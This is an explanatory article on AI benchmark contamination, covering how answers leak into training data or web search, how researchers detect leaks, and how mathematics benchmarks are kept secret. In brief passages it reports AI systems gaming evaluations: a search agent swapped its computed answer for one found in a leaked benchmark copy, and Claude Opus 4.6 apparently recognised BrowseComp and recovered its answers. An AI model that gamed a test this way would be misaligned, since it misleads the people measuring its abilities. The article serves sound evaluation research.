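# Benchmark contamination after solutions become public, and its application to mathematical research problems

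## What a test problem measures and why a public answer spoils it

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Test contamination, also called benchmark contamination or data contamination, is the loss of a problem's value as a test because the system has had access to its answer or to strong hints. Schools face the same difficulty with leaked exams, but it is worse for AI systems because developers train them on text from the public web, where solutions to interesting problems end up. During 2026 contamination became a concern in research mathematics, where unsolved problems had come into use as tests of AI. An unsolved problem has no published answer to leak, but once someone solves it, it can no longer test whether a system can find the first solution.

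Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two benchmark results that changed the course of AI research. In 1987, AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods on a speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which helped bring on about 25 years of low funding. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and money and talent returned.

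### From one score to a wider ability

People set benchmarks to measure an ability, not to find out the answers, which they usually have already. GSM8K, which the AI company OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 school word problems. In one, Ali's class has 120 students, John has two classes that each have an eighth as many, and the solver must find the total for both schools, which is 150. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use GSM8K to show the three parts of a benchmark: a task (answering the word problems), a metric (whether the answer exactly matches the official one), and the phenomenon that these represent (multi-step mathematical reasoning). They use "construct validity", a term from psychological testing, to mean how well a benchmark represents its phenomenon.

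Inferring the phenomenon from a score means generalizing from a sample. Bean and colleagues describe the items as drawn from a much larger set of questions that the setters could have asked. If a system solves 80% of a fair sample, it should solve about 80% of the rest. A sample can mislead even without a leak. Problems from the AIME, an American competition that bans calculators, have numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them is a poor guide to performance with large numbers. A leak is a more serious problem because the system has already seen the sampled questions but not the rest, so its score no longer reliably indicates how it would do on them.

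Concluding that a model "is good at mathematics" because it "can do problems like these" takes a further step. Mathematical ability can't be measured directly, as height can, so it has to be inferred from test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the usual criteria for such an inference: scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and they should agree with one another more closely than with scores on unrelated tests. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) finds that benchmark scores are highly correlated even across different subjects, closely enough for Epoch to combine them into a single index of capability. It leaves open whether a general factor explains the correlation or companies simply work on every subject at once. Either way, people who read one score as a sign of wide ability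 are relying on a pattern in past scores, and that pattern doesn't support the inference when the score came from memory. Benchmark builders don't always argue for the inference either. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% offered any evidence for construct validity.

### How an answer gets into a model

A language model is a large network of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process in which the model works through very large numbers of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, to improve its performance. For text, the basic exercise is to predict what comes next. Developers first train the model on a very large, general body of text, which is called pre-training. In post-training, they train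 it further on narrower material, such as worked solutions and problems with checkable answers.

A trained model stores everything it has learned in the same weights, including general skills such as factoring polynomials and solutions to particular exercises. It produces the same sort of text from both, so an examiner reading a correct proof cannot tell from the text alone whether the model worked it out or remembered it. Even an imperfect memory of a solution can help. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to students who have seen a test and its solutions beforehand. They may not have memorised the answers, but they will certainly do better than students who have not seen them.

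A model's training cutoff is the date after which no new text entered its training data. A solution that first appeared after that date cannot be in the weights, so the cutoff is a tester's simplest protection. However, a published date may not be the training cutoff. Anthropic's documentation page *Choosing a model* distinguishes the training data cutoff from an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were July 2025 and January 2025 respectively. The model might reproduce a proof posted between those dates, such as in April 2025, in full, in fragments or not at all, so a cautious tester has to use the July date.

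Post-training text can also be newer than pre-training text, so a cutoff is a guarantee only if it covers both. Most analyses of contamination stop at the end of pre-training, according to *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026). Testers often cannot apply the rule, because the newest model came out after the newest test. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, Huang (2026) ran a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview five times on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, and it got full marks every time. Google released the model after the competition, and Huang warns in the abstract that contamination could have occurred.

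A training-data cutoff does not help when the system can use the web during the test, because the system can find the answer online while working. This is called search-time contamination.

### Degrees of leakage

A leak can contain much less than a complete solution. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, ranks exposure in four levels, from least to most severe: content derived from the benchmark, information about the benchmark (such as how its answers are distributed), questions without answers, and questions with answers. According to the survey, the milder levels are harder to detect. This scale suits large sets of questions with short answers, but for a single mathematical problem it is more useful to ask how much of the search for a solution the leak eliminates.

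One exercise will serve for most of the degrees. It comes from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, and Skuse, in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, gives it as a specimen. For which values of p does the inequality

3(pq² + p²q + 3q² + 3pq) / (p + q) > 2p²q

hold for every positive q?

A system that has memorized the full solution can reproduce it without searching for one. Rewording the question offers only limited protection. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on items with the same content as test items but different wording. At realistic rates of exposure, this could raise scores on benchmark items the models had not trained on about as much as training on exact copies did. The gain did not carry over to related benchmarks, so it was not a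 gain in general ability.

The final answer to the exercise is that p must be at least 0 and less than 3. If the grader checks only the answer, leaking it is as bad as leaking the whole solution. Such grading is common. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the score. If the grader requires a proof, a leaked answer still weakens the test, because the solver only has to confirm the range instead of finding it, and can drop any line of argument that leads to a different answer.

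Suppose instead that the key method has leaked, through a remark that the bracket factors as q(p + q)(p + 3). Then p + q cancels against the denominator and q cancels on both sides, leaving the quadratic inequality 2p² − 3p − 9 < 0, which holds for p between −3/2 and 3. Negative values drop out because the denominator is zero when q = −p. These steps are routine once the factoring is known. In research, finding the method is often most of the work, so a leaked method can help more than a leaked answer. Which of these two degrees is more serious therefore depends on the problem and on what the grader rewards.

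For a conjecture, a weaker leak is whether the statement is true or false. A solver who does not know must divide the effort between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample. Knowing removes one of the two searches. That saves half the work if the solver would have split it evenly, and far more if the solver would have spent months on the wrong side. No part of the argument has leaked, but the solver has fewer places to look. (On a test that asks only "true or false?", of course, this is the final answer.)

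The weakest form of help is the bare news that someone has solved the problem. For an ordinary benchmark this adds nothing, because a question's presence on the test already implies that an answer exists. It does matter for an open problem, a mathematical question with no known solution. (A problem listed as unsolved may not be open, since lists miss solutions that are already in print.) Someone working on an open problem has to allow for the chance that present methods can't produce a proof, and will sensibly give up at some point. The news removes most of that doubt and justifies a longer search. Knowing who solved it, or how long the proof is, may also suggest which tools to try. An AI system that produces a second solution, meaning one that comes after another solution to the same problem has been announced, always has at least this much help.

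### What a leak does to a score

Two invented examples show the size of the effect. The numbers in both are illustrative.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and solutions to 25 of them have leaked. A system that always recalls the leaked solutions and solves 40% of the problems it has not seen scores 25 + 0.4 × 75 = 55. A better system, with a true solve rate of 50% and no access to the leak, scores only 50. If every system recalls the leaked solutions, the ranking stays the same but the differences shrink. True rates of 40% and 60% become scores of 55 and 70, so a 20-point gap falls to 15. Anyone who knows that exactly 25 problems have leaked can recover the first system's true rate, since (55 − 25) / 75 = 40%. In practice, outsiders rarely know the number, and systems seldom recall either all of the leaked solutions or none of them.

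The second example concerns a single problem, which is the usual situation when the test is a piece of research mathematics. An observer starts with a 10% belief that a system has the ability in question. With the ability, the system would produce a correct proof with probability 0.8; without it, by luck or by some shortcut, with probability 0.01. Bayes' rule gives the belief after a success:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.080 / 0.089, or about 90%.

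Suppose the solution then leaks, and the system recalls it 70% of the time whether or not it has the ability. In the other 30% of cases, it has to work the problem out as before. A system with the ability then succeeds with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, and one without it succeeds with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.703. The same correct proof now raises the observer's belief that the system has the ability from 10% to only about 13%.

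| | No leak | Recall works 5% of the time | Recall works 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with the ability | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Chance of success without it | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Belief after a success | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| Belief after a failure | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The middle column is perhaps the most worrying. A success was strong evidence of the ability because a system without it was so unlikely to succeed. Even a 5% chance of recall makes such a success about six times likelier, so the observer who was 90% sure is now 60% sure. Under these assumptions, a failure is still exactly as strong evidence that the system lacks the ability, because a system fails only when recall has failed too.

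### Saturation and faulty problems

A benchmark can also lose its use through saturation, when systems score so high that it no longer separates them, whether or not answers have leaked. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, the size of difference that chance alone would produce. The result, R, gives a saturation index of exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and close to 0 when it is large. The paper estimates the standard error cautiously, treating a test of n questions as if it had only √n. With this formula, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 90% give an index of 0.83 for a benchmark of 100 questions and 0.16 for one of 10,000. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

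Saturation can be good news. If the benchmark was fair, many systems scoring near the top may mean that they have all mastered the task, which a leak can never show. The two conditions also occur separately. The invented benchmark with the score of 55 is contaminated but far from saturated, and a set of easy sums would saturate even if it were kept secret. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise against relying on a held-out set (test problems that the setters keep private so that they cannot enter training data) as a long-term defence. But their sample had only four private benchmarks against 56 public ones, so it is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy. A held-out set is also meant to prevent leaks, and it may do so even while scores rise to the maximum.

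Skuse reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K little more than two years after the benchmark's release. Bean and colleagues note that performance drops significantly on newly written questions of the same kind, and conclude that contamination has probably contributed to the rise in scores.

Faulty problems distort a score even without a leak or a ceiling. Huang found three errors in the physics olympiad material. One graph shows orbital speeds that fall off faster than is possible without negative mass, two figures contradict each other about whether a source of light is approaching or receding, and the official solution to another part contains a miscalculated formula. A contestant who reasons correctly from such material can lose marks for it. Faults also occur in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Each task asks for a repair to real open-source software,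 and automatic tests check the repair. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and they found material faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. Many of the tests required a detail that was missing from the task description.

Faulty tests and leaks can combine, as they did in one task from OpenAI's audit. The task's tests required a new parameter called "edit_only", which a programmer could not have inferred from the description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it passed because it recalled from the software's release notes that a parameter of that name had been added in about that version. The notes gave only a hint, but because the test was faulty, a model with better judgement and no memory of them would have failed.

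### Why mathematics is a special case

Skuse explains that AI researchers like to test on mathematics because it demands precise step-by-step reasoning and a computer can often check the result without human judgement. Some of the qualities that make mathematics a good test also make a leak permanent. A question about current events goes out of date, and next month's events supply a new one. A school word problem can be given new numbers; if Ali's class has 160 students instead of 120, a memorised answer of 150 no longer helps. A theorem has no numbers to change, and a correct proof stays correct, so it answers the same question whenever it is asked again.

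*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks soon turn up in other repositories, on discussion forums and inside derived datasets, until developers can no longer reliably keep them out of training text. Mathematicians add to this through their ordinary work, which consists largely of explaining arguments to each other. For example, Quanta Magazine reports on a problem about sets of whole numbers that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1981 and that now has its own public web page. A contributor named van Doorn posted progress towards an answer there as a comment. Later the same day, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, replied that he had found a flaw, but after a rapid exchange van Doorn convinced him that the argument was sound. Within a day, the open web held a partial method for the problem and an expert's opinion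 that it worked, although nobody had leaked anything in the ordinary sense.

Each new model has a later cutoff, so a solution published too late to be in one model's training data may be in the next model's. A proof posted in August 2025 was too late for the training data of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5.1 a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, by which time the proof would have had ten months to spread.

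Checking a proof by computer can establish that it is correct, but not whether a model remembered it or worked it out. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and Nature reports that researchers regard translation into Lean as a safer way to catch errors than asking a chatbot to review its own work.

A separate claim is that an AI solution can reduce a problem's research value, meaning the methods, understanding and training that people gain by working on it. Tao (2026) warned in early September that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, might arrive in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Later that month, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians were getting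 little out of OpenAI's solution. This harm is to mathematics rather than to the measurement of models, and either harm can occur without the other. For example, a proof that people find and publish ruins the problem as a test for later models, but the people who worked on it have still gained its research value.

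## 2020 to early 2026: leaked answers in training data and in web search

Researchers can check for leaked answers by searching a model's training text or by examining the model's behaviour. Developers rarely publish their training text, so in most cases only they can search it, and everyone else has to rely on the model's behaviour.

### Searching the training text

OpenAI made an early search of this kind for its language model GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the researchers meant to remove all overlaps with the tests from the training text, but a bug left some in. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they measured how the remaining overlaps affected its test results.

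For each benchmark, OpenAI's researchers flagged every question that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text. They then compared GPT-3's score on the remaining "clean" questions with its score on the whole benchmark. A lower score on the clean questions would suggest that leaks had inflated the overall score.

The check flagged more than half of the questions on a quarter of the benchmarks, but removing the flagged questions hardly changed the score in most cases. Many of the flags were false alarms. In three reading-comprehension benchmarks, the check flagged over 90% of the questions. In every case the researchers inspected, the training text contained the passage but not the questions or answers. In a test of reversed and scrambled words, many flagged items were trivial, such as "kayak", which reads the same backwards. Removing these made the test harder, so the score fell even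 though nothing had leaked.

Where the clean score did fall, the cause was not always clear. The researchers found 132 problems from the Winograd benchmark, which asks what a pronoun refers to, in the training text, and GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the clean subset. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the clean score was 3 percentage points lower, but a model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorise, showed a similar fall. The flagged PIQA questions may have been easier. The main weakness of the comparison is that the remaining questions are not a random sample of the benchmark. If they happen to be easier than the rest, they can hide a real gain from memorised answers.

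Researchers without access to a model's training text have used search engines to look for leaked questions instead. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) combined a search engine with an index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found contamination of 1% to 47% on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Models generally did much better on the leaked questions in two of these, ARC and HellaSwag. The leaks made little difference to scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

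*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) checked MMLU again, using nine questions per subject. It counted a question as contaminated if the top five search results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the correct answer. By this measure, 13.8% of the sample was contaminated, as were 18.1% of the questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. However, search results can't show that a developer trained on those pages, and they omit data that developers bought or commissioned privately.

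All of these checks match words, so they miss content that has been reworded. An invented 20-word question shows how: "A baker makes 12 rolls every morning and sells each roll for 2 euros. How much does she earn weekly?" It contains eight runs of 13 consecutive words, and all eight include the word "roll". If somebody posts the question with "each one" in place of "each roll", a check for 13-word runs finds no match. A longer text needs more changes, about one for every 13 words, but translating it makes them all at once. A mathematician who rewrites a proof in different notation can have much the same effect without meaning to hide the source.

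*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) confirmed that existing checks missed simple variations of test questions, and that a model with 13 billion weights could score drastically higher when these variations stayed in its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues later measured consistent gains from reworded items. The researchers behind the 2023 paper also built a detector, the "LLM decontaminator", which found previously unknown overlaps in real datasets. Matching by meaning produces false matches, though, because two independent problems about the same theorem can look very similar.

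Benchmark creators can make the filtering easier by putting a unique string of characters, known as a canary string, in every file. Model developers can then search the training text for that string and drop each document that contains it. This practice became standard after BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. It works even if the questions are reworded, as long as the string stays in the file.

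*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examined copies of benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where AI researchers share datasets. Many copies lacked the original's marker, which lets developers filter the benchmark out of training data, and in some cases the uploaders had removed it. A forum thread about a single problem usually has no marker to begin with. Even when the marker is present, it works only if the developer does the filtering, and outsiders have to trust that this happens.

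### A memory for the order of the questions

In 2023 a group mostly at Stanford University found a way to test for leaks without seeing the training text. The test uses the probability that a language model assigns to any stretch of text. For most benchmarks, the order of the questions in the published file is arbitrary, so a model that has not trained on the file should assign that order no higher a probability, on average, than a shuffled one. If the published order gets a clearly higher probability, the model has very likely trained on the file.

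Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. In the simple version, the tester shuffles the questions m times and counts the number k of shuffles that the model finds more probable than the published order. The p-value, which is the chance of so extreme a result without a leak, is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1).

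With 99 shuffles, it can never fall below 1 in 100, and a p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles. The main version avoids this expense by splitting the file into blocks, usually 50, and shuffling only within each block. For block i, the tester computes

sᵢ = log p(published order) − average of log p(shuffled orders).

Without a leak, these differences should average zero. A standard t-test shows whether their average is too far above zero to be due to chance.

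The researchers measured the test's sensitivity by training a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, each included between one and 100 times. The test detected every set that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, detection became reliable at about four copies. Oren and colleagues point to earlier work in which a single copy barely raised scores, so for ordinary benchmarks, missing single copies may not matter much.

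They then tried the test on existing models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, with eight benchmarks. Only one result stood out, a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on the easier part of ARC. With nearly 40 comparisons, chance alone would produce a value that low about 4% of the time, so they treated it as no more than a hint. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the same test to open models on multilingual benchmarks, and it flagged every model but one. The flagged models included versions of Llama 2 and Mistral further trained to follow instructions. The two results don't conflict, because a clean result applies only to the benchmark and model version tested.

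The order test detects only verbatim copies. It also needs the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to models often withhold, and a file with many questions. It cannot be used on a single research problem, which has no question order for a model to memorize.

### Old questions against new ones

Another approach is to write a second test that is as hard as the first and has never been public. A model whose score comes partly from leaked questions should do worse on the new ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote such a test, GSM1k, to match the school word problems in GSM8K, and reported the results in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Like Han and colleagues, they worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers.

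The problem writers saw three examples from GSM8K and had to write new problems that took the same number of steps, without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team cut these to 1,205 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models do worse with larger numbers.

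This comparison would be misleading if GSM1k were harder than GSM8K, so Zhang and colleagues checked the difficulty in several ways. They paid people to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a set that also had four GSM8K problems. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Given 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, which suggests that GSM1k is, if anything, slightly easier. Two older models that could not have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both.

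Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new test. (*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) quotes 13%, a figure from an earlier version of the study.) Scores fell most consistently in the Phi and Mistral families, across nearly all model sizes. The most capable models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

A fall shows that the old score was too high but does not identify the cause. If the models had memorized GSM8K, those with the largest falls should also assign unusually high probability to its text. Zhang and colleagues found only a loose relationship, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest falls but did not assign especially high probability to the questions. The researchers suspect that a later stage of its training passed on the correct reasoning without the questions themselves. The Llemma models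 showed almost no fall, although their developers had reported a few GSM8K problems in the training text. A developer can also inflate a score without any leak by training several versions of a model and releasing the one that does best on GSM8K.

An unchanged score doesn't prove that nothing leaked either. A model that can solve all the problems anyway gets the same score with or without the answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation for the strongest models, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't fall, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. They also warn against dismissing every model that has seen the test. Phi-2's score fell by 6% on GSM1k, but it still solved more than half of the problems, all of which were new to it.

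Writing 1,205 problems by hand is slow and expensive, but mathematics competitions produce new ones every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on competition problems within hours or days of their release, before developers have had time to train on them. The study tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

To measure what happens after problems have been online for a while, they also compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a math competition. Since one year's exam may be harder than the other's, they used human results to convert between the scores, matching the score that put a person in the top 10% one year with the score that did so in the other. Many models did better on the 2024 problems than their 2025 scores predicted, often by 10 to 20 percentage points. QwQ-Preview-32B beat the prediction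 by about 40. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition, perhaps because fewer copies of its problems were in circulation.

The AIME sets have only 30 problems a year, so 10 percentage points amount to three problems. All the models also faced the same two sets, so if the 2024 problems happened to suit machines better than people, most models would beat the prediction even without a leak. That would not easily explain a 40-point gap, however, when other models had much smaller gaps on the same problems.

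New competition problems can also resemble ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 problems and found closely similar problems for eight of the 30 from the AIME and one from HMMT. These were mostly easier problems, and the researchers concluded that the overlap did not affect the overall results. Eight out of 30 is still a high proportion for problems meant to be unseen.

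The fresh competitions also showed that much of the ability was real. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four of them in 2025, and it outscored the top 1% of human contestants on AIME and HMMT.

### Questions and repairs recited from memory

Models can sometimes recite benchmark problems from memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for this while trying to explain an odd result. Several groups had reported that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved on mathematics benchmarks even when training rewarded their answers at random. Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training.

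The researchers cut off the end of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and had the models continue from the first part. They counted how often the models reproduced the missing text exactly and how often they went on to give the right answer. They did the same with a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which came out after the models. With the first 60% of each problem as the prompt, the results were as follows.

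| Model and benchmark | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B on MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B on LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

One of the MATH-500 prompts contained only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which are not enough to work out the rest of the question or its answer. Another Qwen model completed the question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. (n has to divide 24, which has seven divisors greater than 1.)

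A model can complete a question correctly without having memorized it. When the prompt contained 80% of each problem, Llama3.1-8B also finished 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems exactly, since the last few words of a question are often easy to guess. The evidence that Qwen had seen the problems is that the gap between the models was large and disappeared on new problems. The test can also miss a leak, because a model may have learned a solution without being able to recite the question.

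To link the memorisation to the odd training results, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen. On these, correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards did not reliably help, and reversed rewards ruined the model's performance. They trace the difference to the training algorithm, which stops rewarding a change once the probability of a word has moved 20% up or down. A word that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach because no probability exceeds 1, so random rewards push it up on balance. A word that starts at 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, so the pushes in the two directions roughly cancel. A memorised answer consists mostly of words with high probabilities, so even random rewards can lead the model to recall it. Because of the leak, people had drawn wrong conclusions about a training method as well as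 about a model's score.

Testers can also question a model about a benchmark directly. OpenAI did this in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs. The company had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff had judged almost impossible, including the one with the unmentioned "edit_only" parameter. For every task in the benchmark, it then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task, its tests and the original programmer's repair, and let it change its approach over 15 turns. Another model graded how much specific information the answers revealed. For the strongest cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5's questions had not given the answer away, and OpenAI's staff read the examples they published.

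All three models could reproduce parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task after seeing a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the description and the fix. OpenAI did not publish the share of the 500 tasks that each model could recall. The audit therefore shows that solutions leaked into the training data of all three models, but not how much the leaks raised their scores.

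The audit's other figure, 59.4%, is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 that the engineers examined, not a rate of contamination. That is about 82 tasks, or roughly 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair, and in 18.8% they checked for features the description didn't mention. Such faults lower a total score while leaks raise it, and nobody can separate the two effects without going through the tasks.

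On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, but OpenAI no longer believed that such gains reflected better programming. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same kind of questioning had revealed fewer and milder leaks, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken as well.

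### Answers found during the test

None of these methods covers a model that finds the answer during the test. Han and colleagues measured this search-time contamination in three web-searching systems from the company Perplexity, using three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions from experts in many fields; SimpleQA, which asks for short facts; and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They recorded every web address the systems retrieved and flagged a question when an address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

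By this measure, the systems found a copy of the benchmark for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA and between 2% and 4% in GPQA. Access to the official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face was restricted, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies. In one logged case, a system calculated a wrong answer, found the official answer in one of these copies, and submitted the official answer instead.

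On Humanity's Last Exam, two systems were more accurate on the flagged questions than on the rest, by over 10 percentage points for one and 20 for the other. The flagged questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on the flagged questions fell by about 15% across the benchmarks. If the 15% means percentage points, the leak added roughly half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam (0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5). This effect is small, but Han and colleagues note that one point can change the ranking on that benchmark.

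The true effect was probably larger, because the check covered only one website. In another experiment, the researchers limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, which suggests that later pages had helped. Some of those pages may have discussed the questions, but others may just have contained useful information. The date filter was also not fully reliable, because it used the dates that web pages give for themselves.

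*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found some contamination in every benchmark it examined. Contamination was worst in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, where the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions were available on the web. The paper recommends testing in a closed environment and keeping a full record of what each system searched for and read. Such records make search-time contamination easier to trace than a leak into training data, because an auditor can see the page that contained the answer. However, Han and colleagues point out that publishing these records can spread the benchmark's questions further.

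Blocking known copies may also fail against a capable system. *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and recovered its answers.

Research mathematics raises a further difficulty because an open problem has no answer key. For a benchmark question, testers can usually distinguish between the answer key, which the system should not see, and background reading, which it may. If an old paper solves a problem that lists still give as unsolved, a system that finds the paper has done what a good literature search should do, but it has not shown that it can solve the problem.

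### What a check can establish

A leak is much easier to prove than to rule out. One recited repair or one logged visit to an answer key is enough to prove it. To rule a leak out, a tester would have to exclude every form it could take, including a translation, a reworded proof, a private dataset and a hint in release notes. Cruz and Aji therefore treat any test that exists before training begins as potentially exposed.

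A check that finds no leak may be only weak evidence that there was none. Suppose, for illustration, that a tester puts the probability of a leak at 50% and uses a check that catches half of all leaks and never raises a false alarm. If the check finds something, there was a leak. If it finds nothing, the probability of a leak falls only to 33%, since 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.50) = 1/3. A second check helps only if it can catch leaks that the first one misses, and two checks that both look for verbatim copies will miss the same paraphrase.

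Most methods of detecting contamination can't be used on a single famous problem in mathematics. There is no list of questions to shuffle, and nobody can write a new problem known to be as hard as, for example, the Riemann hypothesis. Completing the problem's statement from its first few words isn't evidence that a model has seen a solution, because the statement has been in textbooks for decades. A tester can ask the model to recite a known proof, and a developer can search the training text for one, but both may miss a proof in unfamiliar notation or a remark that gave away the main idea. The strongest evidence that a model hasn't seen the solution is usually still a training cutoff before the solution appeared, together with a test run without web access.

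## 2024 to 2026: keeping mathematics problems and answers secret

Leaks are hard to rule out afterwards, so some test builders try to prevent them by keeping problems or answers secret. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, keeps almost all of its questions and answers hidden so that the same test can be used for years. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses each question once and hides the answers only until the test is over.

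### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It describes the benchmark's Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Our World in Data counts 300 problems in the lower tiers and 50 in Tier 4, with only 12 problems public. A model submits its answer as Python code and gets one point for a correct final answer and zero otherwise, so a program can mark it.

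More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or use Overleaf or Colab, online services for writing papers and running code. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of them had not known who was paying. OpenAI had announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch's paper first acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version released that same day.

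Epoch then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions of all but 50. Epoch could test any company's models on them, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in the comments on the LessWrong post and wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. Epoch also wrote in the clarification that it had been allowed to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but that many of them never heard this.

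Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because outsiders couldn't check it and developers often train on data without noticing. Another commenter thought a written promise would at least expose OpenAI to more legal risk if it broke it.

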